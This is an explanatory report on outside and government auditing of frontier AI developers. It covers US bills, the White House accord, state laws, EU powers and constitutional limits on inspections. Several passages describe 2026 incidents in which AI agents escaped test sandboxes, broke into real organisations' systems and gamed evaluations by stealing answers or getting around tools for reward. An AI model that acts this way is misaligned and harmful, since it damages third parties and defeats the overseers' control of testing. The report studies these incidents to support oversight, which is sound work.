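# Government auditors inside AI developers: outside access to red-teaming, data collection and safety procedures

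## What it means to put auditors inside an AI developer

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each tests its own models, writes its own rules about which results should delay a release, and chooses how much of this to publish. Should a government be able to send people into these companies to read their test, data and safety records? Bank regulators already keep examiners inside large banks. AI developers have mostly set their own terms for outside access, and in 2026 a run of accidents during safety testing made those terms a political issue.

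### What a developer does before release

A developer first collects data, including web pages, books, code, conversations, and material it hires contractors to write. Staff filter the data, and a training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts the data well. In a later stage, the program rewards the model for completing tasks, such as repairing software, and the model comes to favour whatever earned the reward.

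Testing overlaps with training. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a few hundred security puzzles with a score at the end. Red-teaming is less structured, with people trying to make the model behave dangerously in order to find its weaknesses. Developers often test for dangerous abilities with the product's safeguards switched off, to measure the underlying model. The developer then has to decide whether to release the model. A safety framework is the developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. A risk report is the developer's written argument that the risks from its models are acceptable.

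All of this leaves records. Data collection produces lists of sources, licences and filtering rules, and training produces logs of what the program rewarded. Testing produces transcripts that record each step the model took and often the reasoning it wrote along the way. The release decision leaves minutes and messages, and people remember the argument. Outsiders see almost none of this. The volume is also large. For Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff went through 141,006 test runs, which were only the cybersecurity runs in which the model could have reached the internet.

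An auditor is an outsider who checks a developer's claims or conduct against evidence the public cannot see. Published scores are a poor substitute for an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a company's test, whether the result would hold elsewhere, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Brundage and colleagues describe two jobs for an audit. The first is to confirm that particular claims are true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, and the second is to measure the company's systems and practices against a standard. The second job matters because a developer can keep all its promises by promising very little. It is also harder at present because the field has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, as Krywko reported in September 2026 in *Can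 independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

### The hacking incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs an online hub for AI models and datasets, told its users in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had spent a weekend moving through its internal systems. The intruder was an autonomous AI agent system, meaning software in which a model carries out long chains of actions without a person directing each one. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know whose model was behind them. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents ran on its GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, with the models' usual refusals turned down. The test machines had no direct internet access, only a proxy for installing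 software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in the proxy, got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its production database to get them.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August moved the known start of the incident back by about two months. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission and one agent use the message board. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has since published its own investigation of the agents' behaviour.

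Companies found other cases once they started looking. Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the package registry's security systems removed it. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. In June, an OpenAI agent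 had entered an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics; OpenAI noticed in August and wrote to a public government mailbox on 10 September, and the message took five more days to reach the cyber department, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI ‘agent’ hacked an Australian public health service website* (2026).

In most of these cases, the developer held the evidence. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and the Australian government learned of its own breach from OpenAI. Outsiders also could not check the companies' explanations. Anthropic at first called its cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning a failure of the model to behave as its makers intend. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the company later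 named two alignment problems as well: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

The same events partly support sceptics of inspection. Both companies searched their own files and reported what they found without an inspector present. The staff who let the test continue after the June alert had far better access than any inspector would, and they still misjudged it. Outside testers also contributed to the problems. Irregular's environment had the open connection, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately allowed network access. The institute found no resulting harm. The incidents therefore make a good case for letting someone independent read the records, but a weaker case that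 an inspector would have prevented the break-ins.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory independent safety testing and mandatory incident disclosure, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Admits Its AI Model Hacked Hugging Face During a Security Test*. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord that includes outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

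### Auditing a model and auditing a company

An audit of a model examines what one system can do and how it behaves. A company audit is wider and covers how well the staff and systems around the models work, including who sees an alert, who may stop a test, what the training program rewards, how well the company protects its model weights, and what it does with models it never sells. Brundage and colleagues favour the wider audit. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer.

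The Hugging Face case fits this argument closely. OpenAI never intended to release the internal prototype, which it identified as the main driver of the intrusion. A perfect audit of that prototype would have shown that it was very good at hacking, which ExploitGym already existed to measure. The audit would have missed the flaw in the proxy and the on-call decision of 27 June, and probably a training problem too. Axios reported that OpenAI found one training run had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round tools that did not work. One agent exploited a vulnerability to reach the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer, and was rewarded.

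The wider audit costs more, exposes more of the company's secrets, and is harder to repeat. Two teams who interview the same engineers may well come away with different impressions, which are harder to compare than scores from the same test on the same model. The wider audit also depends on conversation. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving the auditor nothing, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

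### Four degrees of access

How much outsiders can learn about an AI developer depends on how much access they have and who must grant it. The lowest level is access to published documents only, which is all that readers of Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 have. Most outside assessments of AI companies still rest on public information and public products. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also shared a private version of the report. This let METR compare the two versions, which readers of the public one could not do, and it concluded that the public version "overall understates" how fast the company's AI development was accelerating, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

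The next arrangement is remote testing by an invited evaluator. The developer lets an outside team put questions or tasks to a model, often before release, and may share some internal information, but the team does not work inside the company. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had this kind of access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, have also tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Although both are government bodies, they did this by invitation, and a developer can withdraw access. eSecurity Planet reported that after the summer's incidents Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models while it strengthened its defences,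 a reasonable precaution that came when outsiders had most reason to test the models.

An embedded evaluator works for an independent organisation but has a desk and continuing access inside the company, so far always with the company's consent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They may publish without prior approval, but Anthropic can first remove such things as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is that it cannot publish some safety information because it would help malicious actors or competitors,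 but an evaluator can read it and report a reasoned conclusion.

A government inspector is an auditor who is employed by the state and acts under a legal power, so does not need the company's consent. A resident inspector is a government inspector with a permanent post at one site or firm. Large banks have teams of them, called resident examiners. Anthropic has compared its METR arrangement to bank examination, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs contrasted the two in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of practice, whereas six researchers at a frontier developer will spend most of their time just keeping up with the reading.

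The inspector's power also differs from the legal tools that American officials have already used. In August 2026 the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. Officials issue such a subpoena after they suspect wrongdoing, whereas an inspector could have read the June alert that same month.

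Even so, a right of entry does not settle how far anyone should trust an audit's results. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor has to take the company's word. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible, for technical as well as organisational reasons, so even an inspector with full legal powers would face the same limit.

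As of December 2026, outsiders can read what developers publish, test models by invitation and, at Anthropic, work inside the company as embedded evaluators. Government inspectors have a legal right to enter American banks and work there, but no US federal law yet gives them the same right at a frontier AI developer.

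## What laws, bills and voluntary pledges now let an outsider inspect

As of December 2026, outsiders who want to inspect an American frontier developer still depend mostly on the developer's promises. Six companies have pledged to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Illinois has passed a law requiring annual audits, and a bill in Congress would require audits nationally. The European Union can demand access to a model whether or not the developer agrees. But no law, bill or pledge written for frontier AI gives officials a clear right to enter a company and read its records. American legislators who want inspections mostly assign them to private auditors.

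### Federal arrangements that depend on consent

The oldest federal arrangement dates from August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. CAISI staff test a model and discuss the results with the company. Either company could stop sharing its models without breaking any law.

President Trump added a second voluntary route with an executive order on 2 June 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes the order as setting up federal agency reviews of frontier models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put the review period at 30 days in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is enough time to run many tests, but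 the developer submits a model, so reviewers learn what it can do and much less about how the company works. Such a review could also have missed the unreleased prototype that contributed most to the Hugging Face break-in.

The White House accord of 29 September reaches further into the company, with four layers of control, according to the National Law Review. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risk that they hack into systems they should not access. An internal team checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from both the internal team and the outsider, and makes sure the company acts on them.

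The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, which the White House lists as SpaceX. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, but they are not legally binding. The accord does not set qualifications for the auditor, a test of independence, audit methods or a duty to publish. The company chooses the auditor, no federal agency supervises the process, and a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. The one-page text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

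On 4 October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. One of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, suggested in an interview on 12 October that auditors might report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Kupor said the government would not "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". It is unclear what legal power officials would have to verify compliance, because the product liability and corporate responsibility laws Kupor pointed to mostly apply after something has gone wrong.

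The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. The companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By then they must also announce how they will introduce controls that keep models from getting into "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that January date to review its compliance.

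Awkwardly, the auditors are due a month before the standards they would check the companies against. Stan (2026) also points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have set no date by which an auditor must finish its work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, give the auditor a narrow question, keep the answer private and still meet every deadline that concerns the auditor. Anthropic may already have done more than this by giving METR desks and the right to publish, neither of which the accord required.

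### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, before the summer's hacking incidents came to light. Its main device is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to check AI developers. Under the draft, CAISI would issue the licences. Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire an IVO and submit to an audit at least twice a year, and CAISI's director could ask for more. The developer would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems. (Redaction is the removal of information before publication.)

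The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) would require an applicant for an IVO licence to submit a plan with the tests and methods it would use, and to show that it is independent of the AI industry. CAISI would have to revoke the licence if the IVO's methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. The transparency and audit rules would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them.

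The draft also covered school curricula, research funding and much else, and as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it up. Eleven pieces cleared the House Science Committee in July, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Three sponsors from each party introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte told Saxena that there might be a hearing in November and that the pieces could be combined into one bill for a floor vote in December.

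As of early December, the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. If it does not pass both houses before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. It is the most detailed plan for AI audits that any American legislator has put forward, and it has support from the industry. OpenAI has endorsed it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both already support disclosure and third-party auditing.

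### Who would audit whom under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers. A frontier developer is any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later modifications. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years. It must write and publish a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the bill) and hire an independent third party every year to audit whether it has followed that framework. A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. It must do all of this and keep a licensed IVO on continuous assignment. The commentary *Congress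 moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies are in this top tier.

The yearly auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework, while the IVO would judge whether the framework and the practices around it are good enough. The earlier objection that a developer can keep all its promises by promising very little therefore applies only to companies in the middle tier. For the top tier, the IVO must judge whether the company's precautions are adequate to "ensure that the anticipated benefits of a frontier model" outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a material risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

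That is an unusual standard for an inspector to apply. Bank examiners can compare a bank's capital with a required ratio, but an IVO would have to weigh a new model's hoped-for benefits, which might include future medical discoveries, against a small chance of disaster. Two competent organisations could easily disagree, and a company that expects enormous benefits could justify enormous risks. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the assessments, and these would probably matter more than the definition.

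The IVO's remit covers risks from a company's internal use of its models as well as from the models it releases, so it would have included OpenAI's unreleased prototype in 2026.

### What the auditors could see, and where

For the yearly audit, the developer must give the auditor timely access to all materials, records, personnel and systems reasonably necessary for the job, along with unredacted versions of anything it has published under the act. The access clause for IVOs is almost the same. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. If he is right, including personnel was wise.

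The bill mentions on-site work only as a restriction that the company may impose. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, a large developer may limit the auditor's note-taking and copying, forbid the removal of documents, and set "requirements for on-premises review". The company can therefore require the auditor to read files at its offices. Access to staff and systems would no doubt bring auditors into the building fairly often, but the bill gives them no right to insist on being there, whether through a desk, a permanent presence or unannounced visits. The six METR employees at Anthropic have more on-site access, by the company's consent, than the bill would guarantee an auditor.

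IVOs are better protected against obstruction than the yearly auditors. Any security rules a very large developer imposes on its IVO must be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report must also describe any material limit on what it could examine. The yearly audit has neither safeguard. A middle-tier company could require its auditor to work in a reading room without a notebook, and the public might learn of this only if the auditor mentioned it when describing its methods.

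Under the bill, the IVO would send its assessment to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, at least every six months. The under secretary and the attorney general could ask for the unredacted report and the supporting materials. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check a finding or follow up on an incident. But the bill does not give the under secretary's own staff a right to enter a company, question its employees or run tests on its systems.

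The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to show at a hearing that adequate evidence supports the order. Most of that evidence would have to come from the developer's own reports or from the IVO, which must alert the secretary within 72 hours if it finds such a risk. If the IVO misjudged the risk, the secretary would have no inspectors to send.

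The bill might have shortened the Hugging Face affair. It would require a developer to report a critical safety incident, which includes "loss of control" of a model, within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has happened. If the activity behind OpenAI's alert of 27 June was loss of control, a report would have been due on 30 June, three weeks before OpenAI told the public. But the bill does not define loss of control, and the on-call staff who let the test continue evidently did not think they had lost it. The reporting duty would have depended on that same mistaken judgement. An IVO with continuing access to the logs could have judged separately whether control had been lost.

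The timetable is also slow. If the FRONTIER Act became law in January 2027, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the department licensed the first one with room for a client, so the first compulsory assessment might not happen until mid-2028 or later. The yearly audits would begin by January 2028.

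Some members of Congress want the government to examine models itself. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department run compulsory tests on the most powerful models before developers may sell them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In the House, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to press reports cited in amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The newsletter warns that a shortage of approved assessors could hold up a new company as effectively as a ban. That objection applies at least as strongly to a single government office, because developers would have nowhere else to go.

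Both plans focus on the model. As their supporters describe them, neither would place officials among the staff who run the tests and read the alerts. The FRONTIER Act brings outsiders closer to those staff, but they come from a private firm rather than the government.

### California, New York and Illinois

States moved first. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind the law as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims.

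So far, the arrangement relies more on trust than on verification. SB 53 requires a developer to state how far it used outside evaluators, but a company that used none would comply by saying so. State officials read what the company sends them. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, describes two California measures of 2026 that work as a pair. SB 813 has the state's Government Operations Agency convene working groups to write standards and procedures for independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. By this account, neither measure obliges a developer to let an auditor in.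 AB 1405 could even make access harder for a while, since a research group that a developer already trusts might have to register before it could continue. The governor later asked, in an order of 18 September, whether auditors should be on site, which the California statutes leave open.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, but it sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Its oversight office is in the Department of Financial Services, which has experience with inspections because it examines the state's banks. However, the act's main duties are to publish and report, and a developer can meet them without letting an examiner in.

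Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year. Transparency Coalition reports that the act also sets rules on access, record-keeping and publication. Three states have frontier safety laws, and Illinois is the first of them to require an audit. The auditors are private, as in the federal bills. Virginia has directed a legislative commission to recommend how the state might license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

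The FRONTIER Act would undo much of this by barring states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. A state could not require a developer to open its model weights, training data, source code or evaluation results to an auditor if the purpose was to reduce catastrophic risk. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. The June draft would have overridden state laws for only three years, but the FRONTIER Act's clause has no end date. States would keep their generally applicable laws, so an attorney general could presumably still subpoena a developer as Alabama's did. AB 1405 might survive too, because it binds auditors and the clause protects developers.

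The clause that overrides state law would take effect the day the bill became law, but developers would have up to a year to commission the first federal audit. Illinois's yearly audits could therefore lapse before anything replaced them. The sponsors could fix this by adding one sentence that keeps state audit duties in force until the federal ones begin.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission compulsory powers over developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to judge compliance. Article 92 allows the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to evaluate the model itself, either to judge compliance when the documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk, roughly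 one large enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission may appoint independent experts for this. It can request access through a programming interface, which only lets evaluators query the model (black-box access), or by other technical means, including access to source code. Source code access comes closer to white-box access, in which evaluators can also study the model's internal workings. Article 93 sets out what changes the Commission can then require.

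Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. The Act is the only AI-specific instrument covered here that lets a public authority examine a frontier model against the developer's wishes.

None of the three articles provides for entering premises or interviewing engineers, which limits their use in auditing a company. Officials also have to know roughly what to request, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew that there had been a June alert. Most of the Act's duties apply to models that a developer places on the European market, so it is harder to apply to an internal prototype. Article 92 leaves the practical arrangements for evaluations, including how the Commission selects its experts,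 to separate implementing rules.

Article 75 of the Act as adopted offers a less obvious route to the premises. Where the same company makes both a model and a system built on it, the article gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over that system. These authorities enforce product safety rules, and a 2019 EU regulation allows them to make unannounced inspections and enter business premises. But here the powers cover the system's compliance with the Act, and it would be hard to justify using them to read a developer's red-teaming records on the underlying model.

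Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives the Commission a clear power to inspect the premises of a very large platform or search engine. Its officials, along with any auditors or experts it appoints, may enter, examine and copy records, seal rooms, question staff on the spot, and require explanations of the company's algorithms and data handling. When the Commission orders an inspection by formal decision, the company must submit to it, and national authorities must help if the company resists. The law covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated, including Google Search, Facebook and X, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI business. European officials can therefore already enter the premises of at least three frontier developers, Google, Meta and Musk's company, but only to inspect how they meet their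 duties as platforms, not the safety of their models. Data protection authorities also have powers over premises, limited to the handling of personal data.

The EU adopted the AI Act less than two years after the Digital Services Act and could have copied Article 69 into it, but chose to regulate models largely through documents and technical access. That choice made more sense when people worried mainly about what a model could do than it does after a summer in which the trouble came from test networks, alerts and staff decisions.

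The EU also has a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to having independent external evaluators test their most powerful models. There are exceptions, such as when a model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process, or when the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Meta declined to sign, but it is still subject to Articles 91 to 93, so the AI Office can still get access to its models.

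### The instruments side by side

The table shows the position in early December 2026. "Can the company refuse?" refers only to the outside inspection, not to other duties in the same instrument.

| Instrument | Who inspects | What they may see | On site? | Can the company refuse? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Government testers | Models, before and after release | No | Yes | Voluntary, since 2024 |
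| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies | Models submitted for a 30-day review | No | Yes | Signed, voluntary |
| White House accord | Auditor the company hires | Whether safety controls work; no list of records | Company decides | Yes | Voluntary; auditor due by 31 December 2026, board review by 31 January 2027 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Models, before release | Models go to the department | No | Not law |
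| Great American AI Act | IVO with a CAISI licence | Unredacted records, staff, systems | No separate right of entry | No | Draft; safety rules moved to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Private auditor | Records, staff, systems | If the company requires it | No | Bill in committee |
| FRONTIER Act, ongoing assessment | Licensed IVO | Unredacted records, staff, systems | No separate right of entry | No | Bill in committee |
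| California SB 53 | No compulsory auditor | Published frameworks, incident reports | No | Yes | In force |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registered auditors | No new right of access | No | Yes | Passed in 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No compulsory auditor | Published frameworks, incident reports | No | Yes | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Private auditor, every year | Access that the act lays down | Unclear | No | Signed in 2026 |
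| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | AI Office or its experts | Documents, model, source code | No | No | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators | Models | Company decides | Yes, by not signing | Voluntary, since 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 69 | Commission officials and appointed experts | Records, algorithms, staff explanations | Yes | No | In force, for very large platforms and search engines only |

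## When a government may enter a company without its consent

Congress could pass a law sending government inspectors into frontier developers, but the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, would limit how the law worked. The Supreme Court applies the amendment to business premises as well as homes. The government can still inspect a company it does not suspect of wrongdoing, but it must usually give the company a chance to have a judge or another neutral official review the demand before penalizing it for refusing.

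### Warrants that need no suspicion

In September 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector asked to search the employee work areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. No one had complained about the business; it had come up through the agency's selection process. Bill Barlow, who ran it, refused to let the inspector in without a warrant. The Occupational Safety and Health Act authorised such inspections without one, but the Supreme Court sided with Barlow, five to three, in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978).

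The warrant the Court required is fairly easy to get. For a criminal search, police need probable cause, roughly a good reason to believe they will find evidence of a crime. A safety inspector only has to show that the visit follows a reasonable and neutral plan, such as a schedule for how often to visit each kind of workplace. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the inspector can still arrive unannounced. Justice Stevens, in dissent, thought the Court was wrong both to require a warrant for these inspections and to allow one without probable cause.

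An AI inspection law could pass this test. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the United States has only five to ten frontier developers, so an agency could publish a calendar of visits and present it to a judge. Inspectors could then have entered OpenAI in June 2026 on a scheduled visit, without knowing about that month's alert.

The inspector in Barlow's wanted to look round a workplace, but an AI inspector would mostly read documents, which cause more legal difficulty. The Supreme Court wrote that a search needs an especially careful definition when it covers documents, and it refused to let inspectors go through any records "directly related to the purpose of the inspection" without a warrant. A law that opened "all relevant records" at a developer would be open to a legal challenge. It would be safer to list test transcripts,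 monitoring alerts, records of what training rewarded and minutes of release decisions, and inspectors could ask a judge for more when an alert pointed to records outside the list.

Some of those files also contain the public's conversations with the models. Hans warned in *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (2018) that companies such as Uber and Airbnb were passing more data about individuals to governments than ever, under the guise of regulatory oversight. An inspection law could avoid much of this problem by excluding customers' chats, since the worst events of 2026 happened in the developers' own tests.

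The lower standard also applies only to genuinely regulatory inspections. In May 2025 a federal court in Texas refused to issue an administrative inspection warrant for a workplace immigration raid, according to Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas denies use of administrative inspection warrant*. Prosecutors who suspected a developer of a crime could not use a safety inspection warrant to avoid showing probable cause.

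### Whether AI could be a closely regulated industry

In a few trades, inspectors need no warrant, on the reasoning that anyone who enters a trade under close government supervision can expect little privacy. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *New York v. Burger* (1987). Five police officers had walked into Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of vehicles and parts. He had neither, and they found stolen cars. The Court upheld the inspection and set three conditions for others like it. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the trade, and inspections without a warrant must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by warning owners to expect inspections, defining their scope and limiting the inspectors' discretion.

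An industry does not have to be old to qualify for warrantless inspection. In *Burger*, the Supreme Court repeated its reasoning from an earlier case about mines that, if age were the only test, the government could never inspect new industries with enormous safety problems, such as nuclear power, without a warrant. Government lawyers would cite that passage to defend an AI law.

Developers would cite the Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an operator who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court struck down the rule five to four. It counted only four closely regulated industries in 45 years of cases: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. It did not add hotels because they are not "intrinsically dangerous", even if criminals use them, and because most rules hotels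 follow also apply to many other businesses. Rory Little's *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* read the decision as narrowing the earlier doctrine.

A developer could argue that a chatbot is like a hotel, mostly harmless and open to abuse by a few customers. The Hugging Face break-in weakens that argument, because no customer was involved and the danger came from the developer's own models and tests. A better argument is that little regulation exists yet, since state frontier laws are very new and the main federal arrangements are voluntary. An inspection clause probably could not fill that gap by itself. In *Patel*, the city did not argue that its register rule made hotels closely regulated. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as whole companies, much as American law treats financial firms and insurers. If Congress did that, with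 duties that applied almost only to a handful of developers, the exemption for closely regulated industries would be much easier to defend.

Lower courts have applied the exemption more broadly than *Patel* might suggest. Maine requires lobstermen with federal permits to carry GPS trackers, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule. The Supreme Court declined to hear the lobstermen's case on 5 October 2026, according to Associated Press' *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*, but that does not mean the justices approved of the ruling. Maine's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) points out that the lobsterman had conceded that his industry was closely regulated, which an AI developer is unlikely to do. In April 2026, a New York judge ruled that the city could demand trip data from ride-hailing companies, treating their industry as closely regulated, according to the Cato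 Institute's *Wheely v. City of New York*. The case is on appeal, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amicus Brief Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* argues that the judge stretched the exemption too far.

Even if AI qualified as a closely regulated industry, a law allowing warrantless inspections would still have to meet the three *Burger* conditions. The government's interest in preventing mass deaths or large cyberattacks is clearly substantial. It would be harder to show that inspectors need to enter without warrants. Police need to inspect junkyards without warning because stolen parts move through them quickly, but OpenAI could still reconstruct the events of May and June from its records in August. Getting warrants would also take little paperwork, because there would be so few companies to inspect.

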